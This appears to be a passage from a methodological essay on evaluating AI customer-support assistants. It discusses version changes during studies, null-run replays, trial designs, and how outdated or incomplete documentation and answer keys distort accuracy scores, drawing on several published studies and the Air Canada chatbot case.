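| Overfitting | The researchers chose and tuned the metric's features on the 79 earlier answers | Hold back some of the earlier answers and test the metric on them |
| Different messages | Support staff learned to reword their questions to get better answers | Put both sets of messages to one version of the chatbot |
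| Different raters | Employees decided which answers to rate | Have the same people rate answers from both batches, mixed and unmarked |
| A changed chatbot | Developers kept working on it | Put one set of messages to both versions |

Lassche and colleagues themselves call the metric "possibly overfitted". Before scoring an answer, the program uses lists of keywords to decide whether it can score that kind of question. The F1 score for this step, which is 1 when the program picks out every suitable message and no others, fell from 0.96 on the first batch to 0.77 on the second. The changed chatbot cannot have caused this drop directly, because the program sorts the questions without looking at the answers. The drop therefore supports either overfitting or a difference between the messages in the two batches.

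Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested more directly whether LLM judges trained on answers from older, weaker models can grade answers from newer, stronger ones. Each judge had to choose between a right and a wrong answer, both written by the same model. On olympiad-style mathematics problems, all nine judges, trained from three underlying models by three methods, did worse on answers from the newer models.

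Part of the decline may come from harder problems, because strong models seldom get easy problems wrong, so those problems supply few pairs of right and wrong answers. A second comparison avoids this difficulty by testing different judges on the same pairs from the newer models. Judges trained on newer answers always outperformed those trained on older ones, by up to 7.6 percentage points, and they graded the older answers about as well as the judges trained on those answers. AFAS's metric is a hand-built formula, so the size of these effects does not apply to it. But the results are good reason not to assume that a grader that worked well on last year's answers will work equally well on this year's.

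### The metric and the assistant

The transferability argument is about the metric, and changing the assistant during a study weakens claims about a metric less than claims about the assistant. Researchers test a metric by comparing its score with a person's rating of the same answer. If the two agree in five known configurations, the variety strengthens the case for the metric. A claim that the chatbot gets 80% of questions right does not rest on this kind of comparison. If five configurations produced the answers, the 80% is a pooled score and may not match the accuracy of any of them.

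Pooling answers from different versions of a chatbot can also make a poor metric look good. A metric might simply give longer answers higher scores, although length is unrelated to truth in either version. If version 1 writes short answers that average two stars and version 2 writes long answers that average four, the metric's scores will rise with the ratings across all the answers, even if the metric does not distinguish good answers from bad ones within either version. AFAS would need the correlation for each version separately to show that the metric works on both.

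### Pinning and logging

The simplest way to know which configuration produced an answer is to use only one. Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) found in *AskALCF* that this can take more than choosing fixed settings. They built a program that assigns a likely cause to each failure of the support assistant at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, a US supercomputing centre. The program uses a language model to turn a user's question into several search queries. The team requested a temperature of zero, which is meant to remove most of the chance from the model's choice of words, but the service that passed requests to the model ignored this setting. Two otherwise identical runs produced different queries for all 78 test questions, which changed the diagnosis for 16% of turns (a turn is one question and its answer). The researchers therefore saved one set of queries and reused it in all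 their tests.

Few operators can keep a product in daily use unchanged for long, but they can log what changes. For each answer, the log should include the time, as much of the configuration as the operator can see, the retrieved passages and any tool output. Evaluators can then report results by version, though each result will be less precise because it rests on fewer ratings. If the 154 later ratings at AFAS had come equally from five configurations, each would have about 31. A one-star rate of 20% would then have a standard error of 7 percentage points.

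Evaluators are tempted to merge results afterwards when groups are small, and how they merge them can affect the findings. Sarkar had measured some combinations of model and prompt more than once and needed a rule for choosing which measurement to use. Switching between two equally defensible rules changed the results for four of the eight models and moved the study's main figure by 7 percentage points. Evaluators should therefore choose the rule before they see the results and keep the raw answers so that others can try a different one.

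### Replay and null runs

With a log of real questions, an operator can compare versions without waiting for new users. A replay that allows for chance has five steps:

1. Save a set of questions, together with the earlier conversation and any data the assistant needs to answer them.
2. Run them through the current configuration.
3. Run them through the same configuration again, with stored replies switched off. This is the null run.
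4. Change one thing and run the questions once more.
5. Judge all the answers without knowing which run produced them, and compare the changed version with the null run.

People often skip the null run, which repeats an unchanged configuration, because it seems redundant. In the replay experiments of Jiang and colleagues, rerunning an unchanged configuration altered roughly a quarter of the individual responses. An overall score can hide these changes. In one run, 27 of 188 turns got a different result while the overall rate rose by only 0.016, which is consistent with 15 changes that raised the rate and 12 that lowered it.

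The diagnostic program's output also varied, though less. The team reworded a prompt without changing its meaning and ran the program twice with the new wording. Compared with the original, 9 of 171 diagnoses changed in one run and 11 in the other. Only two diagnoses changed both times, so dropping a few unstable cases would not have removed the noise. An improvement that altered ten diagnoses would produce a similar count. Before testing a change, the researchers therefore predicted which cases would improve and which would stay the same, and they accepted the change only if both predictions came true.

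They also tried to stop the support assistant from asking unnecessary follow-up questions. They rewrote its system prompt and replayed 288 user questions with two language models.

| Follow-up questions asked, out of 288 turns | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | 145 | 69 |
| Current prompt again (null run) | 128 | 68 |
| New prompt | 101 | 37 |

Without the null run, the team would have credited the new prompt with removing 44 follow-up questions for Claude Opus 4.8. The null run, in which the prompt stayed the same, had 17 fewer questions, which leaves 27. For GPT-5.6, the null run made almost no difference. With the new prompt, both models also failed more often to ask when they did need more information. Because answers changed even where the researchers expected no effect, they could not be sure that the new instruction was responsible. They say they would need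 to test a placebo prompt, with a different but irrelevant edit, to find out.

### Why failures improve by themselves

An operator is most likely to skip the null run, a rerun with nothing changed, when it matters most, after collecting bad answers and trying to repair them. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, an assistant always fails on 100, fails half the time on 200 and never fails on the other 700. In a first run it fails on about 200 questions, 100 from each of the first two groups. If the team reruns those 200 without changing anything, the assistant fails again on the 100 it always fails, but on only about 50 of the others. Failures drop from about 200 to 150, and a team that had attempted a repair could wrongly credit it with fixing a quarter of them.

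The improvement on the rerun questions is regression to the mean. The team reran only the questions that had failed, which was partly bad luck, and the bad luck did not repeat. About 50 of the questions that passed the first time would now fail, but the team doesn't see those failures because it doesn't rerun those questions. All 1,000 questions together would still produce about 200 failures.

The chosen questions all failed the first time, so almost any second run will look like an improvement. The team should therefore rerun the same failures both with and without the repair. If 120 fail with the repair and 150 without it, the repair has fixed about 30, although a comparison with the original 200 failures would suggest 80. The team should also rerun a sample of the successes, in case the repair broke something.

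### Running versions at the same time

Replaying recorded conversations with a new version of an assistant cannot show how people would respond to it, because the recorded users cannot rephrase, complain or give up in reaction to its answers. An operator needs an A/B test with randomly assigned users to learn that.

Medical statisticians have studied the problems that arise when the compared groups come from different periods. In a platform trial, several treatments share one control group, and new treatments can join while the trial is running. If a treatment joins in June, the control patients from before June are non-concurrent controls for it, because they could not have been randomly assigned to it. Bofill Roig, Burgwinkel and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, explain that including these patients increases a trial's power to detect an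 effect but can bias the estimate if outcomes change over time. They reviewed 37 regulatory guidelines on such controls and on controls from outside a trial, and in 30 they found the concern that the groups might not be comparable. An operator that compares the May version of an assistant with the June version has only non-concurrent controls.

Running both versions at once may not be enough if their shares of the traffic change. *Estimands and estimation in trials with time trends* (2026) warns that even trials with only concurrent controls may need to adjust for the period when the allocation ratio changes. Cautious operators change this ratio by giving a new version to a few users first and to more later. In this example, the versions are equally good and the questions get harder in the second week.

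| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 810 of 900 correct (90%) | 90 of 100 correct (90%) |
| Week 2 | 350 of 500 correct (70%) | 350 of 500 correct (70%) |
| Both weeks | 1,160 of 1,400 correct (82.9%) | 440 of 600 correct (73.3%) |

The new version seems 9.5 points worse only because most of its questions came in the hard week. Comparing the versions within each week removes this false difference.

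A statistical model can make the same correction by giving each period its own baseline. According to *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, this works well if time affects all the groups equally, but can give biased results otherwise. For example, a new tax law might make the answers of a version with an old index wrong without affecting the other version. For operators that release updates constantly, *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* suggests using the platform design itself, in which each new version joins as another group and old versions leave when they are no longer relevant.

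An operator that cannot run two versions at once, for example because a whole support team has to share one screen, can switch between them, perhaps choosing each day's version at random. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) cites a 1941 study that alternated the diets of individual dairy cows to compare milk yields. The difficulty is carryover. A cow's yield on Tuesday may still depend on Monday's feed, and an employee who got curt answers from Monday's version may write longer questions on Tuesday.

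Under the assumptions of that paper, the error of a simple switchback cannot shrink faster than 1/∛*T*, where *T* is the number of time periods. Halving the error takes at least eight times as many periods, whereas an ordinary average needs four times as many observations. The proposed remedy is to discard the observations made within a set time after each switch. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) adds that precision depends on the number of assignments, so the estimates tend to vary a lot. Two weeks of daily switching provide only 14 assignments, regardless of how many customers write in.

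### An adjustment period before the main one

A team that needs real users to finish its product can make changes in the first weeks and base its main conclusion on the period that follows. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues did this at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). Penda's assistant, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes and decisions and to show a red alert for serious problems. Penda randomly assigned about half of the clinicians at each clinic to use the tool. For the others, it ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have received.

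During the induction period, from January 30 to February 28, 2025, Penda revised the prompts and alert thresholds and rewrote slow code so that replies took less than three seconds on average. The main period ran from March 1 to April 18. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the whole study. OpenAI funded the work and took part in the analysis.

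| Relative reduction in errors with the tool | Induction period | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Investigations | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

About 40% of the visits fell in the induction period, so a pooled figure of roughly 9% for treatment errors would have understated the finished tool's effect. Because both groups of clinicians worked through the same weeks, a seasonal change in illnesses would have affected both and could not by itself have produced the 12.7% figure.

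It is harder to say why the tool did better in the main period. Korom and colleagues treat the improvement as evidence for what they call active deployment. In the first month, Penda noticed that clinicians with the tool left serious (red) alerts unresolved almost as often as those without it. It then introduced coaching, appointed advocates in each clinic and showed clinicians how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts later fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other. But the tool had also become faster and its alerts better adjusted, and clinicians had had a month to get used to it. To isolate the effect of coaching, Penda would have had to coach only some of the clinicians who had the tool.

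The increase is also uncertain. The two figures for treatment errors differ by about 1.8 standard errors, calculated from the published confidence intervals, and the reduction in investigation errors was smaller in the main period. The main result does not depend on the increase, because it compares clinicians with and without the tool in the same seven weeks.

A team should set the length of the adjustment period in advance. If it can choose the main period's start date after seeing the results, it can keep discarding bad weeks until it reaches a good one.

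### An assistant repaired every day

Some assistants are not in use long enough for an adjustment period. *Adobe Summit Concierge Evaluation with Human in the Loop* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that answered questions from people attending Adobe's annual conference, such as where to park or when a speaker was on. Experts reviewed test conversations twice a day, and the team fixed the problems they found while the conference was still running. The team also wrote new material to fill gaps in the information available to the assistant. Leaving the assistant unchanged to get a clean measurement would have meant giving visitors answers that Adobe knew were wrong.

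Over four days the experts reviewed 624 conversations, between 82 and 245 a day. They found that 436, or 69.9%, needed no further action. These include valid answers, questions outside the assistant's scope and errors that the team had already fixed, so 69.9% is not the share of correct answers. If the assistant gave a wrong room number in the morning and the team corrected it before the afternoon review, that conversation would count as needing no further action. The category makes sense for managing repairs, because the team needed to know what was left to do, and the reviews identified 188 problems to work on.

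Chen and colleagues also report that the share of questions the assistant wrongly treated as out of scope fell from 4% to 3%. They would have needed about 5,300 questions before the repairs and as many after to have an 80% chance of detecting a true change of that size. The questions may have changed too, since people ask about parking when they arrive and about the next session once they are inside.

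The team could have repaired the assistant just as quickly and still measured it. Reviewers would record whether each answer was right when the assistant gave it and, separately, whether the fault still needed fixing. The team would log the time of every repair. After the conference, it could replay a random sample of visitors' questions once through the opening configuration and twice through the closing one, using the second closing run as the null run.

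Adobe would have to prepare for that replay before the event began. "Where is my next session?" has a different answer at ten o'clock and at noon, so the replay has to restore the original time. The assistant also looked up each visitor's schedule in another company's event software when the visitor asked. Visitors kept adding and removing sessions, so Adobe could not replay those questions fairly unless it had saved what the software returned.

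## How outdated or incomplete documents distort a score

Even if Adobe replayed the conference questions perfectly, it would still have to decide which answers were right. Suppose the organisers move a session to another room and forget to update the schedule. The assistant names the old room, a reviewer checks the answer against the same schedule and marks it correct, and the visitor goes to the wrong room. Keeping the assistant's configuration fixed would not prevent this error, because it comes from the outdated schedule and not from a change in the assistant.

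### Three roles for one document

A help page can have three roles in an evaluation. It is the assistant's source if the assistant retrieves passages from it. It is the answer key if a person or program checks answers against it. It is the annotator's reference if the person judging an answer reads it to find out what is true.

At AFAS the help documents had all three. The chatbot answered from them, and the metric checked each answer against the passages the chatbot had retrieved. The metric was based on a decision tree, a series of questions that separates true answers from untrue ones. Lassche, who drew most of the tree, did not know the product at that stage and judged the example answers from the same passages. Lassche and colleagues chose this arrangement because the metric would also use only those passages.

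The employees who gave the star ratings relied on their own experience. They gave some true answers three stars or fewer because they knew a better solution that was not in the passages. These ratings can reveal faults in the documents that the metric cannot. Lassche and colleagues call this threat hard to mitigate and advise organisations to ask whether they are evaluating "the correctness of the bot, or the documentation".

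Many LLM judges are designed to check answers only against the supplied documents. In *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026), the judge gives each answer a "correctness" score that measures agreement with the retrieved text. The grading instructions in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) forbid the judge to infer correctness from external knowledge. Such a rule is sensible because the judge's own knowledge may be wrong or older than the documents. But a judge that follows it has to accept an answer that matches an outdated document, even if the judge's training data contained the correction.

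### Supported answers and correct answers

A supported answer agrees with the grounding documents, and a correct answer is true when the customer receives it. Suppose a customer asks how many invoices she can export at once. In March the developers raised the limit from 500 to 2,000, but the help page still lists 500.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the help page | In February, the assistant answers 500 | In April, it still answers 500 |
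| Not supported by the help page | In April, it answers 2,000, perhaps because of a forum post in the model's training data | In April, it answers 1,000 |

An evaluator who checks these answers against the help page will accept 500 in both months and reject 2,000 along with 1,000.

The check cannot detect the mistake in April because the answer and the answer key come from the same page. Agreement between two sources is good evidence only if one could be wrong without the other. Whatever figure is on the page, the assistant repeats it and the check confirms it. Asking more questions or hiring more judges would not help as long as everyone relies on that page.

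If the company had no page about export limits, any specific figure would be unsupported, including the true one. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* shows how often this can happen even to experienced human operators. A program compared 8,680 factual claims from their replies with the knowledge base and the recorded customer data, and could fully verify only 74.8%. About half of the unresolved claims concerned missing or incomplete customer records. Operators make mistakes too, but many of these claims were probably true statements about records that only the operators could see. An evaluator who used the same material as an answer key would have faulted the operators for about a quarter of their claims.

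That study's hallucination rate includes answers with unsupported assertions, though many readers will take a hallucination to be a falsehood. Lassche and colleagues describe a "correct hallucination" in which the chatbot explained that clicking the salary button shows a salary overview. The retrieved text did not state this, but the button's name implied it.

An accurate document can also mislead. *Before the Ticket* (2026) describes a university support assistant that draws on resolved support requests. The assistant's largest quality risk was "faithful reproduction of the wrong thing", which occurred when an employee had solved a problem by doing something the assistant cannot do. For example, an employee may truthfully write "I have raised your storage limit", but the statement is false if the assistant repeats it to the next user.

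If *b* is the share of answers that are supported but wrong, and *c* the share that are correct but unsupported, then

score against the documents − share of correct answers = *b* − *c*.

The two scores can therefore be equal even when the documents are poor. If *b* and *c* are both 10%, the errors cancel out in the total, although one answer in five has received the wrong verdict.

Measuring support is still worthwhile. It shows whether the assistant invents things, and it takes much less work than finding out the truth about every question. An operator may also prefer an assistant that never goes beyond the documents, since one that guesses correctly once may guess wrongly the next time. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), which distinguishes grounded answers from correct ones, adds that users of knowledge-intensive applications often care more about verifiability than correctness.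 The share of supported answers becomes misleading when someone reports it as the assistant's accuracy.

### How the ranking can reverse

Operators often use a score to choose between two assistants, and a small share of outdated documents can make them choose the worse one. Suppose 10% of customers' questions have an outdated document, and an answer that follows it is wrong. For the other 90%, the documents are sound, and an answer is correct only if it follows them.

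Assistant A follows the documents 90% of the time, whether they are sound or outdated. When it departs from an outdated document, it is right half the time. Assistant B also follows sound documents 90% of the time but follows outdated ones only 40% of the time, and it is always right when it departs from them.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a sound document: correct | 810 | 810 |
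| Departs from a sound document: wrong | 90 | 90 |
| Follows an outdated document: wrong | 90 | 40 |
| Departs from an outdated document: correct | 5 | 60 |
| Departs from an outdated document: wrong | 5 | 0 |
| Score against the documents | 900 (90%) | 850 (85%) |
| Correct answers | 815 (81.5%) | 870 (87%) |

Measured against the documents, A is 5 points better. Measured by correct answers, B is 5.5 points better.

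To see which assumptions matter, let *u* be the share of questions with an outdated document, *f* the rate at which an assistant follows sound documents, *g* the rate at which it follows outdated ones, and *r* the share of its departures from outdated documents that are right. Then

score against the documents = (1 − *u*)*f* + *ug*,

share of correct answers = (1 − *u*)*f* + *u*(1 − *g*)*r*,

and the difference between them is *u*[*g* − (1 − *g*)*r*]. For A this is 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.085, so the documents flatter it by 8.5 points. For B it is 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.6 × 1) = −0.02, so they make it look 2 points worse than it is.

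The ranking reverses, with B giving more correct answers than A, if more than one in twelve of B's departures from outdated documents is right. B's behaviour on sound documents matters more. If B followed those less than about 84% of the time, A would be the better assistant. An assistant that ignores documents indiscriminately therefore gets no overall benefit from ignoring the outdated ones.

The assumption that half of A's departures are right is a guess, but there is some evidence for it. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with a commercial search engine in which the model was right in 47.4% of its conflicts with the retrieved text. That figure covers conflicts of every kind, so it is only a rough guide to conflicts with outdated pages.

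The University of Notre Dame warns its staff that a chatbot without maintenance "keeps answering, just increasingly wrongly". Suppose assistant A starts with perfect documents, and each month another 1% of questions comes to depend on an outdated page. By the same formulas, its share of correct answers falls from 90% to about 80% after a year, but its score against the documents stays at 90%. A manager who tracks that score every month would not see the decline.

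The ranking of real systems can also change when the answer key changes. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, Michaels and Johnson (2026) describe entering four systems in a contest that supplied ten documents with each of 47 scientific questions. The organisers compared the systems' answers with reference answers that the contestants could not see. Michaels and Johnson separately used an LLM judge to measure how many claims in each answer the ten documents supported.

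| System | Overlap in wording with the reference answers | Share of claims supported by the ten documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.188 | 0.559 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.169 | 0.553 |
| Gemma 4 with ordinary retrieval | 0.132 | 0.741 |
| Gemma 4 with extra checks on passages and citations | 0.126 | 0.784 |

The two strongest models gave the answers that were closest to the reference answers and least supported by the documents. Michaels and Johnson conclude that these models relied mostly on what they had learned in training. But overlap in wording is a poor measure of truth, and it penalises a system for declining to answer when the documents don't help, as the most heavily checked system did. The study used only one judge and did not establish that any document was outdated. It shows that the choice of answer key can determine which system scores highest, but it doesn't show which of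 these systems was correct more often.

### What models do with an outdated passage

Whether assistants in use behave more like A or like B depends on how language models treat outdated text. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this with facts that changed between monthly Wikipedia snapshots. They gave the models passages that contained the current fact, the outdated fact, or related text without the answer. They labelled each passage with the date of its last change, gave the models the current date, and instructed them to prefer the latest information.

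The table compares two sets of three passages. In one set, an outdated passage replaces one of the two unhelpful ones. The remaining answers expressed uncertainty.

| Model | Current passage and two unhelpful ones | Current, outdated and one unhelpful passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% right, 4% wrong | 81% right, 14% wrong |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% right, 5% wrong | 67% right, 19% wrong |
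| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% right, 4% wrong | 54% right, 20% wrong |

The models were given the right answer every time, with a later date on it. When the search found only an outdated passage, the models gave more wrong answers than when it found neither the outdated nor the current version, because they more often responded "I don't know" without a relevant passage.

The order of the passages also affected accuracy. Given only the current and the outdated passage, Qwen was right 42% of the time if the current one came first and 70% if it came last. The largest Llama model did better with the current passage first (90%) than last (75%). Ouyang and colleagues also made the search engine favour recent documents. This reduced the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five results from 88% to about 50%, but the share with a current document also fell, from 87% to 70%.

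Those models date from 2024, but newer ones are also affected. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which an official source had reversed an earlier position. They first asked each model the questions without any document and kept only those it answered correctly. Then they added one outdated document. With no instruction to trust it, a Llama model switched to a wrong answer on 30% of these questions and a Qwen model on 37%. When the prompt told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 changed 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing a single outdated document.

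Operators often write such instructions to stop a model from inventing things, and they work when the documents are good. In the same experiments, the models followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials. But an assistant that follows nearly everything it retrieves resembles assistant A, and its score against those documents will be too high. With the instruction, outdated documents overturned up to 91% of correct answers in medicine but only 17–35% in software.

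Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of the reversals and changed only the date on which the model had to answer, so that the same document was valid in one version and outdated in the other. The models barely adjusted. Once the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model adjusted correctly in all 50 cases and the largest Llama model in 47 to 50, depending on the format. An operator could attach such information to superseded rules that it has to keep, for example because they still apply to last year's tax returns, but not to a page that nobody knows is out of date.

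However, *IRB* (2026) reports that when retrieval fails, models that know the right answer tend to rely on it, and others often decline to answer. Outdated pages may have a different effect because a model can often recognize a passage about something else, whereas an outdated page contains an answer to the exact question asked.

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) directly compared the effects of unrelated and obsolete text in an artificial test with two Qwen models. Both models became less accurate when an obsolete statement replaced an unrelated one, and every answer that the replacement changed from right to wrong contained the obsolete value.

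An assistant can also be wrong when it departs from its documents. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, studied the opposite case, in which the documentation is current and the model's knowledge is old. They asked 11 models to write code using 270 recent changes to popular Python libraries. When the models were given only a short description of each change, about 75% of their programs adopted it at least in part, and 43% of those ran. Full documentation raised the share that ran to 66%. Of the programs that did not adopt the change, 16% used the old version of the command. When an assistant contradicts its documents, an evaluator therefore cannot tell which of them is out of date without checking.

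### Ninety-two gaps in 43 days

*Mind the Gap* describes documentation faults found at a working support desk. Its author, Lorenzo Masoero of Amazon, ran a group of AI agents for 43 days on the support queue of a service that analyses A/B tests. One agent drafted an answer to each ticket from the documentation alone. When a human engineer's reply contained something the draft lacked, the system worked out what the documentation needed and recorded a gap. It processed 499 tickets and recorded 92 gaps in five categories. The table gives Masoero's examples and the likely effect of each fault on a score measured against the documents.

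| Fault | Example | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A new feature has no page | A true answer counts as unsupported |
| Stale | Developers changed a threshold, but the old value is still on the page | The old value counts as right and the new one as wrong |
| Contradictory | The tutorial recommends method A and the reference guide method B | The verdict depends on which page the evaluator uses |
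| Ambiguous | According to the page, a task "may take some time" | Almost any waiting time counts as supported |
| Broken link | A "see also" link points to a page that has moved | The assistant or the evaluator may overlook an existing answer |

More than 90% of the gaps were missing pages or passages. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues found that 76% of the facts the Argonne assistant failed to retrieve were in its documents.

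Masoero's proportion partly reflects how the system looked for gaps. At least 62 of the 92 came from support tickets, and a ticket exposes a stale page only if a customer asks about its subject. One agent was assigned to find pages made stale by changes to the program code, but it recorded nothing in the 43 days. It could check only the 21 documents that a list linked to the relevant code. The count may therefore understate how common stale pages were, and Masoero expects a higher share in services whose settings change quickly.

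One ticket shows how missing documentation can lead to a wrong answer that looks well supported. A user reported that a long-running analysis job had disappeared from the portal. The agent suggested, based on the documentation, that an automated process had replaced the job or that the default view was hiding it. The engineer knew that a scheduled update had restarted the computer in the middle of the job, and that the restarted job faced an undocumented time limit. Masoero calls the agent's answer "coherent and grounded, but wrong". Checking the answer against the documentation would not have revealed the error, because the pages were incomplete but not false.

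Masoero instead used the engineers' replies as the answer key. This avoids the shared error, but engineers write short replies about the problem at hand, while the agent's answers contained many additional claims. Three LLM judges compared 1,121 claims from 192 answers with the engineers' replies.

| Majority verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The reply confirms the claim | 245 | 21.9% |
| The reply contradicts the claim | 57 | 5.1% |
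| The reply does not address the claim | 813 | 72.5% |
| No majority | 6 | 0.5% |

Among the 302 claims that the replies addressed, 81.1% were correct. Accuracy falls to 21.9% if every other claim counts as an error, and rises to 94.9% if every claim that no reply contradicted counts as correct. The 81.1% describes the whole set only if the unaddressed claims were right about as often as the addressed ones, which nobody checked. The unaddressed claims may have been correct more often, since many could be background taken straight from the documentation, or they may have contained mistakes that the engineer had no reason to mention.

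The choice of judge also matters. In a separate test, Masoero gave the claims to a fourth judge from the same model family as the agent. It marked 279 correct and 164 incorrect, which would put accuracy on the addressed claims at 63%. One might have expected a judge from the agent's own family to be more lenient.

Better documentation would not prevent every omission. In 83.9% of the 192 pairs, the judges found that the engineer had made a correct and relevant point that the agent had left out. These points typically concerned permissions, whom to contact or the temporary state of the system. Customers can learn from a help page how to request access, but not that a particular computer restarted this morning.

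To test whether repairing the documentation improved the answers, Masoero selected 35 repaired gaps where the agent had not expressed high confidence in its first answer. The agent answered each ticket again using the same model and prompt but the updated documentation. Judges who did not know which answer came first preferred the later one in 25 of the 35 cases (71.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 84%). One author also compared the same pairs blind and got a similar result.

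The repairs plausibly helped, since an assistant can hardly explain a time limit it cannot look up. But the comparison has no control run with the old documentation. Masoero chose tickets on which the agent had been unsure, so a second attempt might have been somewhat better even without the repairs, through regression to the mean. The edit history supports the claim that the repairs came after the system had found the gaps, but only seven of the 92 gaps have an edit marked with the gap it fixed.

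The test also used the same tickets that had led to the repairs. If an engineer explains a time limit, someone adds it to the documentation, and the agent then answers the same ticket correctly, this shows that the agent is using the new information. Masoero has not yet measured whether the repair also helps when another customer asks a slightly different question.

### How common outdated documents and answer keys are

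No study seems to measure *u*, the share of customers' questions that have an outdated document. The nearest evidence comes from software projects, where researchers can compare the documentation with the program it describes. Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022), in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, looked for names of functions, settings and other parts of a program that remained in the documentation after developers had deleted them from the code. Of the 1,000 most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, 28.9% contained at least one such reference when the study was done, and 82.3% had contained one at some point. These references typically stayed for years before anyone fixed them.

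One outdated name in a large manual may affect very few questions, so 28.9% is not an estimate of *u*. The method also misses pages where the instructions are wrong but every name still exists. For example, it would miss the invoice limit of 500, because only the setting's value changed, not its name.

AI programming assistants could make the problem worse by changing software faster than people document it. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026), in *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 29,669 sets of code changes written by AI agents and found that 63.2% included no change to a documentation file. Many of these changes may not have needed one, and the study has no figure for human programmers. More worryingly, when agents changed a code file without updating the documentation, a later change to that file included a documentation update within 90 days in only 24%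 of cases, compared with 48% when the earlier change had included one.

The files that instruct AI assistants go out of date too. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) found apparently outdated references in these files in 23% of 356 projects, but 36% of the hits the researchers inspected were false or ambiguous.

Answer keys become outdated in the same way. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines five widely used collections of test questions, published between 2017 and 2023. The researchers selected the questions whose answers can change and searched the internet for the current answers. By July 2025, the key was outdated for between 24% and 64% of these questions, depending on the collection. For example, one key still named China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it. The percentages exclude questions with permanent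 answers, which most of the collections also contain. They are approximate, because annotators accepted only about 90% of the retrieved answers they reviewed.

Like assistant B, models lose points for correct answers when the answer key is outdated, and those that know the most recent facts lose the most. On 24% of the time-sensitive questions in the Natural Questions collection, GPT-4o mini gave an up-to-date answer that was marked wrong under the old key, compared with under 10% for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

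BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions from 2019, resembles a support desk in that each question comes with a passage to answer from. Without the passages, Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the answer key. With the passages, it agreed with the key 12.2 points more often than with current facts. The old passages drew the model towards outdated answers, which the equally old key marked as correct.

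## Telling the assistant's failures from its documents' failures

If the answer key and the documents contain the same mistake, as happened in BoolQ, the score will not show it. Lassche and colleagues ask organisations to choose whether to evaluate the chatbot or its documentation. That choice depends on how the result will be used.

### Who needs the distinction

Customers do not need to know whether the assistant or its documents failed. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*, the chatbot suggested that he could apply for the reduction after his trip and linked to a page with the opposite rule. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable in February 2024. Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* quotes tribunal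 member Christopher Rivers, who saw "no difference whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot". Moffatt would have lost the same money if the page had been wrong and the chatbot had repeated it accurately.

The airline's developers did need to know whether the fault lay with the chatbot or its documents. Rewriting the policy page would have achieved nothing, because the page was already correct. But that does not prove the chatbot misread the page, since it may have drawn on another text that was wrong.

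A manager deciding whether an assistant can work without supervision should count every wrong answer, whatever its cause. Excusing errors that come from the documents would be misleading, especially as the operator usually writes those too. A team choosing between two models has reason to look at both the share of answers that are correct and the share that follow the documents. If the writers are about to correct the outdated pages, a model that follows documents closely will soon do better; otherwise, the current share of correct answers is the better guide.

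People fixing an assistant need to know why its answers fail. AFAS passes feedback on its chatbot's answers to its documentation team, which can then find weak help pages. Lassche and colleagues compare the chatbot to a new colleague who has read flawed documentation. But a one-star rating does not show whether the chatbot used a bad page, used the wrong page or misinterpreted a good one.

### Did the passages contain an answer?

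*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test that separates some of these cases. A question has sufficient context if at least one answer is plausible given the retrieved passages. If the passages are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, the context is insufficient. For example, a passage that places Ali in Paris is not enough to tell which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but adding a passage about his train journey to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

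The test needs only the question and the passages, so it works on live questions that have no answer key. It can also run automatically. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases.

Models can answer correctly without sufficient context. In the study, the strongest models were right 35–62% of the time in such cases, sometimes because they knew the answer from training and sometimes because they guessed between two options. Models also failed on some questions despite having sufficient context, usually by giving a wrong answer rather than declining to answer.

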